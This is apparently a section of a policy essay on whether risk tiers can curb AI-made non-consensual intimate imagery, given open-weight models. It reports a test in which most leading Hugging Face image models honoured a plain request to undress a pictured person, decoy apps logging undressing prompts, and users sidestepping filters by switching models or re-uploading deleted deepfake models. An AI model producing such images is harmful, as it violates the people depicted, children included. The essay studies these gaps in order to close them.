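A risk tier restrains only the developer that adopts it. If ChatGPT refuses to undress a woman in a photograph, the user can look for an open-weight model that will, and recent evidence shows that this takes very little effort. This is a more serious objection to tiers than any dispute about their weights and thresholds.

In July 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examined Hugging Face, which lets people run many of the AI models it hosts in free web apps called Spaces. The group identified the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, as ranked by Hugging Face on June 25. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and the same plain request for a topless version, without trying to trick the model. Seven of the nine leading models complied.

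Some Hugging Face Spaces existed specifically to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics found them with a simple search for demos tagged as not safe for work. Users did not have to install anything or own a powerful computer, because Hugging Face supplied the computing power.

The group also set up decoy editing Spaces that recorded requests but never made an image. The decoys received more than 1,000 prompts in seven days, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual prompts asked for someone to be undressed, which amounts to at least 600 attempts. About 95% of them targeted women, and nearly 7% involved children.

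These percentages show what people asked the decoys to do, and they may not apply to image editing on Hugging Face as a whole. They are also shares of prompts, not of users, and someone who received no picture may well have tried again, which would inflate the total. Still, several hundred attempts to undress people in one week, on tools that did not work, are hard to dismiss.

Banning the underlying technique would be impractical. Undressing tools use inpainting, in which a model fills in part of a picture to match the rest. Photographers use the same technique to remove strangers from beach photos, and face-swapping apps for jokes between friends rely on much the same technology as those for sexual deepfakes. USENIX describes nudification sites that advertise their use of inpainting and the number of images used in training. One site claims over 100,000 daily users, though it has reason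 to exaggerate.

Open-weight abuse appears to be quite concentrated, which weakens the objection. The objection would be close to decisive if the abuse were spread evenly over thousands of models and websites. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) examined videos shared online, user forums and the history of image generators. It found that a few models, including the Wan 2.x family, accounted for a disproportionate share of sexual AI video. Modified versions of Wan circulated mostly through a few distribution platforms, including CivitAI. Ding and colleagues' map of the technologies behind NCII also includes many businesses that an abuser depends on.

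Not every blocked user switches to an open model. If a filter stopped 1,000 users from making one image each, and 600 of them then made theirs with an open model, there would still be 400 fewer images. There seems to be no good measurement of the real proportion who switch, but a teenager acting on impulse is probably much less likely to do so than a man who runs a deepfake forum.

### What a tier could still change

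A developer gives up full control of a model by publishing its weights. It can no longer repair a filter on users' computers or suspend their accounts. ETSI assumes in three of its five stages (deployment, maintenance and end of life) that somebody still operates the system. A developer that assessed deepfake risk before publishing could at least decide with that risk in mind. The case for a strict test is stronger for open weights than for a hosted product because a mistake is permanent.

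Developers already distinguish between hosted and open models. According to Wu and colleagues, Alibaba offers Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro as a hosted service and publishes the weights of Qwen-Image 2.1. The open model accepts up to ten reference images and the hosted one no more than three, so the version with fewer controls is not weaker in every way. In the illustrative scheme, a Level 3 result might mean that the developer keeps the weights private until it has found safeguards that still work after the model is downloaded. Researchers and small companies would lose some of the benefits of open models, and a rival might publish a similar model anyway. Licences are a poor substitute for keeping the weights private, since a ban on commercial use is unlikely to deter someone willing to make NCII.

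Hosting rules could have a quicker effect because they apply to models that already exist. Hugging Face's policies prohibit NCII, but AI Forensics says the company does not consistently enforce them with automated safeguards, IBTimes UK reports. The group recommends filtering prompts and scanning the images that Spaces produce. In August it built a prototype that tests whether an app can generate NCII, and used it to find such Spaces automatically. If a small non-profit could do this within weeks, a large host should be able to check its most popular Spaces.

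A host could use the same check to set different rules for different forms of access. It might allow researchers to download a general image model but refuse to run it in a free public app without filters. This would remove the version that requires only a photograph and a browser, though skilled users could still abuse the model.

Uploaders will try to get around such rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that users appeared to have copied much of CivitAI's collection of celebrity deepfake models to Hugging Face. One prolific uploader mentioned a CivitAI archive project in their profile. The accounts were still active when the article appeared. Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report it. Removing models one at a time will not work well if the same files reappear under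 another account, so hosts would need to recognise copies and share what they learn.

Developers can intervene earlier, by excluding child sexual abuse material from the training data and reducing the amount of nudity in it. This may make the original model worse at producing NCII, but users can train a copy further on their own images (fine-tuning). The specialised celebrity models show that people do this and share the results.

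The obvious test of a fine-tuned model is to make it generate the forbidden images, which could itself be a crime when they show children. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes looking for traces of such material in the model's parameters and internal calculations, without producing any images. The method combines several kinds of analysis, partly because the prompts that trigger abusive output may be disguised. It still needs to be tested in controlled experiments, but if it works, a host could screen a model when someone uploads it, before anyone uses it on a photograph of a classmate, for example.
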